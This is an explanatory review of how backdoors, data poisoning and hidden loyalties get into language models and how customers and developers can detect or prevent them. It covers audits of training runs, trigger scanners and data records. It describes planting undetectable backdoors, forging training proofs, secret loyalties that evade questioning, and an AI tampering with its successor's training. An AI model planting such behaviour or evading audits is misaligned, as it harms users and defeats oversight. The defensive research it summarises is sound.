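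The researchers built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than 1%, so the model would have passed the customer's test, which would have had no images with the sticker. In a related experiment, they retrained a backdoored model to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained model still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

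### Backdoors that testing can't find

A more thorough customer might try thousands of stickers or examine the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models even this would fail, because no algorithm running in a realistic amount of time can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The proof assumes, like most of cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

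One version of the result applies to every kind of classifier when the customer can only test the model's outputs. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks the input for a hidden digital signature and changes the output if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, and the customer can't make one without the trainer's secret key, so the customer can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This version assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. It isn't designed to hide the extra component from someone who reads the weights.

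The stronger version holds even if the customer has all the weights and the training data, but the researchers proved it only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. One of them classifies an input x by the sign of this sum:

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

The trainer draws the numbers g and b at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights w. A dishonest trainer draws g from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can make a small change to x that reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore the classification. Detecting the pattern would require the customer to solve lattice problems, which underlie much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

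This trainer uses the right data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who checks everything else would still miss the backdoor. The researchers suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together, in which case one honest server is enough to prevent this tampering.

The stronger version doesn't cover language models. Their weights also start as random numbers, but training changes them, and the researchers left open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive training. A host can also write a backdoor directly into the finished weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 method that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The method is meant to stop even a customer who has the weights from finding an input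 that triggers the backdoor.

Kaneko also proved that an attacker can't get this protection by poisoning labelled examples alone. If a model can learn the trigger's secret rule from such examples, a defender with equally many can learn it in the same way.

To test this, Kaneko trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed reply when a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. When the rule depended on a single position, the poisoned models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the poisoned models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

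The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which a customer normally doesn't. Even so, it indicates that a data supplier who can only add labelled examples has to plant a rule that others could also learn, while a host that controls the weights or the random numbers doesn't have to.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their method avoids giving the model the attacker's input directly.

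They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate:

(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

This takes three calls to the program, on inputs an attacker can't predict. If the errors are independent, all three calls are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct.

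The method requires a way to work out the answer to a question from the answers to random questions. The researchers proved that this is possible when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no problems, including those that a short decision tree can solve. Nobody has shown how to do this for a request to write an email, so the method does not yet help a customer with a language model.

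The customer can try to disable a backdoor by adding random noise to the input and averaging the results, but Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it. Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. They proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that it behaves the same but ordinary further training leaves it unchanged.

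### Keeping a record of the training run

If examining the model isn't enough, the customer can check the training itself. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to do this without repeating the whole run:

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records its settings and which examples it used at each step.
2. The checker loads one of the saved copies and repeats the training up to the next one.
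3. The checker measures the distance between its own weights and the trainer's, and accepts the segment if the distance is below a set limit.

The limit can't be zero, because graphics processors introduce small differences even when everybody is honest. To save computing power, the checker can examine only the segments where the weights changed most, since a forged record would probably contain some large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

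Other researchers soon found ways to forge a proof with less computation. In one attack, the forger creates a series of saved copies so close together that every difference falls within the limit. Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the method's inventors, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that a checker could block this attack by requiring more frequent copies. But they also developed attacks that took less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. Checking only the largest changes was a weakness, because a forger could influence which segments the checker chose. The team concluded that nobody can prove a check of this kind secure without understanding much better how noise affects training.

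Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two safeguards and called the result proof-of-training-data. The first fixes the run's random numbers in advance. The trainer calculates a seed, the number from which software generates all the others, from content hashes (H) of the training examples d₁ to dₙ and a short random number r:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

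Changing a single example changes the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The trainer therefore can't choose convenient starting weights and has little room to tamper with the random numbers in the way described above.

The other safeguard uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For each saved copy, the checker calculates:

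memorisation of an example = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

This number should jump in the first copy saved after the model trained on the example. If it doesn't, the trainer may have skipped the example. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computing power of the original run, plus whatever is needed to repeat suspicious segments. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion.

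The memorisation test can't reveal secret additions, because the checker doesn't know which examples to test. In one experiment, the researchers added undeclared program code to one of the run's 18 segments. The weights changed noticeably more in that segment, and repeating it exposed the addition. But the code made up 5% of the segment's 490 million or so tokens, or about 25 million, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment contained only 420,000. The researchers acknowledge that their checking method can't yet detect a backdoor that needs so little data, or one that needs only a small change to the weights. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the trainer doesn't know the data in advance.

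### Repeating a run exactly

Two machines usually don't produce identical results from the same training, because they round numbers and add them in different orders. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, because it rounds down after each addition, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) as 1.01. Training involves an enormous number of additions, so the differences build up. A checker therefore usually can't use a limit of zero, which would let it notice even one extra document.

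Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, solved this for small models. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each layer of the network, and records which way it rounded any number close to a rounding boundary. An auditor with a different graphics processor repeats the run and rounds those numbers the same way. Both sides store content hashes of their saved weights in a structure that lets them find the first mismatch by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 saved copies.

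The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA processor, both for GPT-2 and for an image model with 23 million parameters. The trainer needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual. The auditor has to repeat the whole run, so the method is mainly useful for settling a dispute once the customer is suspicious.

Two projects from 2026 work with larger models. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Anyone can repeat one of its 80,957 steps on an NVIDIA processor, an ordinary computer processor or an Apple chip, and should get exactly the published result. The plan is for many volunteers to check different steps and together cover the whole run. The researchers work for Gensyn, which is building a network for training models on other people's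 machines, so they have a commercial interest in such checks. Training was about five times slower than with standard software, a slowdown few commercial developers would accept.

Auditing adds less overhead if the auditor uses the same type of processor and the same software as the host. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got exactly the same result each time. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the settings and records needed for these checks made training 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the training texts.

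They also tested a complete audit. A simulated host fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, skipped one update and falsified its reports for two others. The auditor chose ten steps at random and found one of the false reports in the eighth one it checked. The training took about six minutes and the audit about two and a half. When the researchers had the auditor check the other two altered steps, it caught both.

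### How many segments to check

Suppose a host altered k of the N segments in a training run, and the customer repeats m segments chosen at random. If an altered segment always fails the check, the chance of catching the host is about:

1 − (1 − k/N)^m

The table gives this chance for a run of 200 segments.

| Segments repeated | 1 altered | 5 altered | 10 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 22.4% | 40.1% |
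| 50 | 22.2% | 71.8% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 92.0% | 99.4% |

The formula allows for the customer picking the same segment twice. A customer who avoids repeats does slightly better. For ten checks, Xia and colleagues calculate exact chances of 5.0%, 22.8% and 40.9%.

Spot checks therefore work well against a host that cuts corners throughout the run, but much less well against one that plants a backdoor. Such a host could put all its poison into one segment or edit the weights once. The later segments would pass, because the host would compute them correctly from the altered weights. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, the customer would have to repeat 190 of the 200.

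A host that attacks many customers is more likely to be caught. If 50 customers each check 10 of the 200 segments in their own training run, and the host has altered one segment in every run, the chance that at least one customer notices is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the host had attacked only one of these customers, the chance would be 5%.

The customer must also do the checks in the right order. The host has to hand over content hashes of all its records before anyone chooses which segments to check, or it could alter the segments it knew would not be checked. The customer also has to confirm that the delivered model matches the last hash, since the host could otherwise change the weights after an honest run.

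Checking the segments that look most unusual can shorten an audit, but it can also lengthen it. Xia and colleagues measured the time needed for a 90% chance of picking an altered step in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the simulated host had changed the learning rate, concentrating on unusual steps cut the time by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the host had skipped updates, the same strategy took 38% longer than choosing at random. The researchers had to know which steps were altered to set the number of checks, and a real customer wouldn't know this. Somebody planting a backdoor would presumably try to make the altered steps look ordinary, so random choice is probably safer.

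In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine occasional repeats with quick measurements of how the model behaves during training. They tested this method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and report that it adds little work for the trainer. The method is also meant to show whether the trainer used or left out a particular piece of data.

### Cryptographic proofs

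A host could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it carried out every training step correctly. The customer can check such a proof in far less time than the training took, and a "zero-knowledge" proof also hides the data and weights from whoever checks it. This would avoid the risk of a spot check missing an incorrect step, but producing the proofs takes a great deal of computing.

According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), one earlier system needed 882 seconds for each training step of VGG-11, an old and fairly small image model. Srivastava and colleagues put that figure at 22 minutes. They needed six seconds per step to train the same kind of model and repeat the step.

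Proofs are more practical for LoRA fine-tuning because it trains few weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on how many weights LoRA adds. A run of 10,000 steps would need between 47 and 87 hours of proving. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop.

*zkLLMPoT* reduces the computation needed by certifying the outcome of training instead of each step. This could show that a host delivered a model of the promised quality, but a backdoored model can also meet a quality target, as the street sign classifier did. A proof of every step would be much more useful to a customer worried about backdoors.

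### Confidential computing

All the methods so far let the host see the data and then try to catch it cheating. Confidential computing is meant to keep the host from seeing or changing anything in the first place. It relies on a processor with a protected mode, and a typical job goes like this:

1. The processor encrypts what it writes to main memory, using a key that the host can't read.
2. It calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that belongs to the chip. This step is called attestation.
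3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expected.
4. If both are right, the customer sends the key that unlocks its training data.

If the hardware works as intended, the host's staff can't read the data or weights, or swap the training program without changing the hash. They can still see how long the job takes and roughly how much data moves in and out. Attestation doesn't show that the program is safe, so the customer needs to examine it or trust somebody who has.

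Training in this mode is somewhat slower. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that customers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one graphics processor. With that key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one.

In 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected modes of Intel and AMD server processors. In each, someone with access to the server placed a small device between the processor and its memory, which let them get around the encryption and, in some cases, recover attestation keys. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their designs are meant to stop.

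That exclusion matters here because the host owns the building and can open the server. Confidential computing therefore protects well against an intruder on the network or a curious employee without access to the machines, but much less well against a host determined to cheat.

### What the customer gives up

A developer that trains on its own machines doesn't have to show its data to anyone. If it uses an outside platform, who else can see the data depends on how the platform's work is checked.

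| Method | Can the host read the data? | Can the checker read the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating segments | Yes | Yes, for the chosen segments |
| Zero-knowledge proof by the host | Yes | No |
| Confidential computing | Not unless somebody breaks the protection | The customer checks only the attestation |

A customer with suitable machines can repeat segments of the training itself, but many customers use a platform because they don't have those machines. Hiring an auditor means giving the data and partly trained weights to another company, which could leak or steal them. A hospital with patient records might reasonably consider that a bigger danger than a backdoor.

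For a small job with data that isn't secret, the simplest check may be to pay two providers to run it and compare the results. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a customer could have two competing providers audit each other. A fine-tuning run like the six-minute one in *ReplayAudit* would be cheap to repeat in full, which avoids the risk that spot checks miss something. Both providers would need the same base model and software that gives identical results.

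Customers of a managed fine-tuning service often can't do any of this. If the base model's weights are secret, only an auditor whom the provider trusts with them can repeat the training run, and the customer has to trust the auditor's report. A customer who rents machines and trains an openly published model can check much more, but also has to do more of the work.

Even a perfect check can only confirm that the host used the agreed data and procedure. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that the customer itself supplied, and Donaghy and colleagues say their method does not remove a model's biases. If the firm with the cooking assistant uploaded its 50 poisoned answers, an honest host would train on them. Every segment would match, and the assistant would still praise the custard. The firm would at least know that the poison came from its own data, the base model or the software it had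 approved.

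## Do these precautions need data records and model audits behind them?

Filters, vetted datasets and outside platforms all depend on honest people to run them. A filter can't remove a file that an employee adds after it has run, and a vetted dataset gives no protection if an intruder changes the developer's copy. Some researchers therefore want developers to be able to check afterwards whether prevention failed. They propose keeping a record of everything the model trained on, in a form nobody can secretly alter, and auditing the finished model for planted behaviour.

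### Attackers who can write to the training data

In information security, confidentiality means keeping data secret and integrity means keeping it free of unauthorised changes. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that governments and companies have neglected integrity. Altering a model's training data may affect everyone who uses the model, whereas stealing a copy of its weights leaves the original unchanged.

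Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones. They are particularly worried about senior executives, who can often override security rules and give a business reason for unusual access. An AI system could also be the attacker. Developers use their models to write code and want them to automate AI research, so a model with goals of its own might tamper with its successor's training. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne thought models probably couldn't do this yet but might soon.

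An insider can read the filter's code, test poison against it, and add far more poison than a stranger could. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough for a backdoor, an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of poison has to plant 287 million. That is only 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token corpus, but it is about 250,000 documents. A stranger would struggle to get that many into the corpus, while an employee with write access to the storage could add them all at once.

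### Hidden loyalties

These researchers are most concerned about attacks that give a model a hidden loyalty. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define this as a model's tendency to advance a specific actor's interests without its users, operators or auditors knowing. The actor, whom they call the principal, could be a state or an executive at an AI company.

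Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty deliberately, and sorts loyalties by how often they are active and how freely the model chooses its actions. The cooking assistant's loyalty is narrow because the assistant acts on it only when a user mentions rhubarb, and then only by praising one custard. With a broad loyalty, the assistant would look for ways to help the custard company in every conversation and choose among them itself, perhaps criticizing a rival's recipe. Researchers have built narrow loyalties, but it is an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones.

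The summary also mentions Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended. If so, the behavior doesn't meet the definition, but it shows what a loyalty in a widely used model might look like.

Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) argues that the danger becomes serious once AI systems can carry out AI research, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors. Banerjee is more optimistic about defence, because there are few people a model could plausibly be loyal to. The list has about 25 people if it includes only senior officials and company leaders, or 500 to 2,000 with all the technical insiders. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them.

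### Forethought's three plans

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) sets out which defences a company would need. Forethought, a research organisation, describes it as a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. The note considers three attacks: a loyalty that is always active, a loyalty that needs a trigger, and a trigger that removes the model's safety rules. It also compares three levels of security.

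| | Tamper-proof record of all training data | Protection against model swaps | Audit of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan C | No | No | Yes |

In a model swap, the attacker replaces the approved model, or its standing instructions, with a different version. Under Plan C, the attacker can fine-tune a disloyal copy and put it into service after the auditors have examined the original, so they don't need to poison anything. Forethought regards model swaps as a pure security problem that machine-learning research can't solve.

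Plan B closes that route, but an attacker can still slip unrecorded data into training, and auditors then have to find its effects on the model without knowing what to look for. Forethought expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run. Under Plan A, the company can filter all the data and use the saved copy to guide its audits. Forethought thinks companies will more likely than not adopt Plan A before data poisoning becomes catastrophic, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, they may only have time for Plan B.

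For this reason the note would give about 55% of new research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C, even though it considers Plan A the best protection. It proposes contests between a red team that plants a behaviour and a blue team that tries to detect it:

1. The blue team sets up good filters and audits and stops changing them.
2. The red team tries to get an attack past them. If it fails, it gets more advantages, such as more poisoned data, a chance to practise against the defences, or access to the half-trained model.
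3. Once an attack works, the red team stops changing it and the blue team improves its defences.
4. If the blue team still can't win reliably, it gets an extra security measure, such as keeping its filter secret.

The last step would show companies which measures they need to start building early. In a Plan B contest, the blue team might also plant ten triggers of its own and train them away, hoping the unknown trigger disappears too. The note reports no results from such contests, so its ranking of the plans is based on argument.

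Forethought suspected in January that leading companies were at Plan C, and Banerjee doubted in a May essay that they had the necessary logging and monitoring. These are outsiders' impressions. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 lists the kinds of data it used, but readers can't tell from such a list whether the company would notice a file that an employee added later. Outsiders can inspect the published data for Olmo 3, but they would still need something like proof-of-training-data to confirm that the model was trained on exactly those files.

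### Questioning a model that has a secret

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment of 2024 is the main reason to doubt that ordinary safety training removes backdoors. The researchers planted backdoors in their own models and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the model look safer than it was.

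In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested auditors by having some teams train models with hidden objectives and other teams try to discover those objectives. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), tools that split a model's activations into recognisable features could reveal the objective, but direct questions never did under realistic conditions. Kwon and colleagues summarise the results of questioning as mixed.

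Lamerton and Roger then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to be loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. They did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not.

The auditors could question the models but not inspect their weights. They tried five techniques, including direct questions and writing the first words of the model's answer. None exposed the loyalty when the auditors knew only that models can have one, or even when they knew what activated it. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed it in 10% to 17% of attempts. The samples were small, with 30 answers for each technique and model.

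This makes Banerjee's short list of principals less reassuring. An auditor has to guess both the principal and the condition that activates the loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger suggest perhaps 20 automated conversations for each combination. If there were 100 possible conditions, 25 principals would require 50,000 conversations, which a large company could run, but 2,000 principals would require four million. Even when the auditing program was given the correct principal and condition, the loyalty appeared in only 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. The smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers before any loyalty training.

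### Scanning a model for its trigger

Auditors with access to the weights can do more. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training data. Microsoft explained in February that the scanner first gets the suspect model to reproduce fragments of its training data and picks out suspicious phrases. It then measures how each phrase affects the model. A real trigger makes the output unusually predictable and draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Auditors don't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour to use the scanner, and it involves no further training.

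AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports tests of a scanner on 47 backdoored models. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed sentence. The other six wrote insecure code after the trigger, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance (0.8^13) of passing the same test.

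The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A trigger that depends on meaning may be much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's basic idea on a model whose backdoor responded to a user's obsession with a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only the sampling step, but the scanner can't examine a trigger that doesn't appear in its samples.

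*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* goes further and argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Models contain countless harmless responses that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a user asks for Spanish, so a search for backdoor-like behavior would produce many false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results show that this claim is too strong for backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, but it may well be right about hidden loyalties.

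Another approach is to monitor the model during use with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that recognised when *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous case scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. The probes didn't need examples of the trigger, but an attacker who knew about a probe might be able to train a model to evade it.

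### Looking for edited weights

Banerjee and Aarne gave direct changes to a model's weights a lower priority than poisoned data, because crude changes such as random noise noticeably worsen the model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a careful edit can avoid this. One of its backdoors changed fewer than ten neurons in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model kept most of its ability in mathematics and on command-line tasks.

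The researchers then measured how reliably AI agents find such edits. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each examined 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, with up to two hours per model. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger or the edit's location. The table excludes cases where an agent reached no decision.

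| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost always right when it flagged a model, but it never declared one clean. Claude Opus 5.5 gave clear answers but passed 47 edited models as clean.

The researchers also built a detector from five measurements of the weights, some taken from the agents' analyses. It caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Its test was easier because the detector had learned from other models with the same kind of edit.

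Even these false alarm rates would be a problem for a site that hosts many models. If 100 of 100,000 models had been edited, the detector would flag about 91 of them along with 9,670 clean models. GPT-6 Astra would flag about 73 edited models and 970 clean ones, so about 7% of its alarms would be real.

In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. The comparison can reveal this attack because it changes a few weights by a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. It probably wouldn't expose a backdoor from poisoned training data, which arises through ordinary training.

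### What a data record adds

Most audits are difficult because the auditor doesn't know the trigger, but with an ordinary backdoor, the trigger is in the poisoned data. Banerjee points out that a developer with a complete, tamper-proof copy of the data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. In the cooking example, the firm would ask its assistant all 10,000 training questions. The answers to the 50 poisoned questions about rhubarb would praise one custard unusually often, and the firm could notice this without having suspected rhubarb beforehand.

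Lamerton and Roger's results also suggest that data is easier to check than a finished model. The researchers diluted their poison with ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were.

| Poisoning rate | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
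| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The judge seems to have given its top rating to between a third and a half of the poison. That would make it a poor filter, but a single alarming conversation is enough to start an investigation. The poison was blatant, since it encouraged political violence. The same check would probably miss data like *Phantom Transfer*'s, which got past judges that had been told about the attack.

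A developer could make such a record by logging a content hash of every batch that enters training and keeping the log on storage that allows additions but no changes. Banerjee and Aarne would also require two people to approve any change to a dataset, record which model wrote each synthetic item, and log every cleaning step. They suggest occasionally planting known poison to check that nobody has disabled the filter.

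Even a complete record has limits. It can show that an employee added a file, but not that an approved file is safe. Rerunning the data works only if the developer can recognise the bad behaviour and the trigger is present. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act like the good robot of the second *Terminator* film. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the evil robot's goals, which appeared nowhere in the training data.

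### Who needs them

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures slow researchers down and that storing the model's state after every training step would take too much space. For OPEN-1B, a copy of the weights after each of the 80,957 steps would fill about 259 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, while all the training text would fill about 1.6 terabytes at four bytes per token. A developer can therefore keep all its data and only occasional copies of the weights. Running all the data through a model again would be more demanding than storing it, because processing a text without training on it still takes about a third of the computation of training on it.

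Small developers have less reason to fear a state or a disloyal executive, and the public cases involve people who posted text online. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor by placing text in public code repositories. Banerjee adds that Pliny accidentally did the same to Grok 4 through posts on X. But Banerjee found no good evidence that Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites with millions of articles, has changed any model through its training data.

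Against attackers like these, a small firm would probably gain more from filtering its data and limiting how much it accepts from each source than from searching for hidden loyalties. It can still save its fine-tuning data and the hashes, which takes almost no effort for 10,000 examples, and rerun every prompt after training. If it starts from a downloaded model, it should also compare the file's hash with the publisher's.

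A company whose model writes code for thousands of others has much more to lose, and its own staff and AI agents can often write to the training data. For such a company, keeping a data record is probably more urgent than auditing the model, because an audit can examine the finished model at any time, but nobody can reconstruct a reliable record of the data after training ends.
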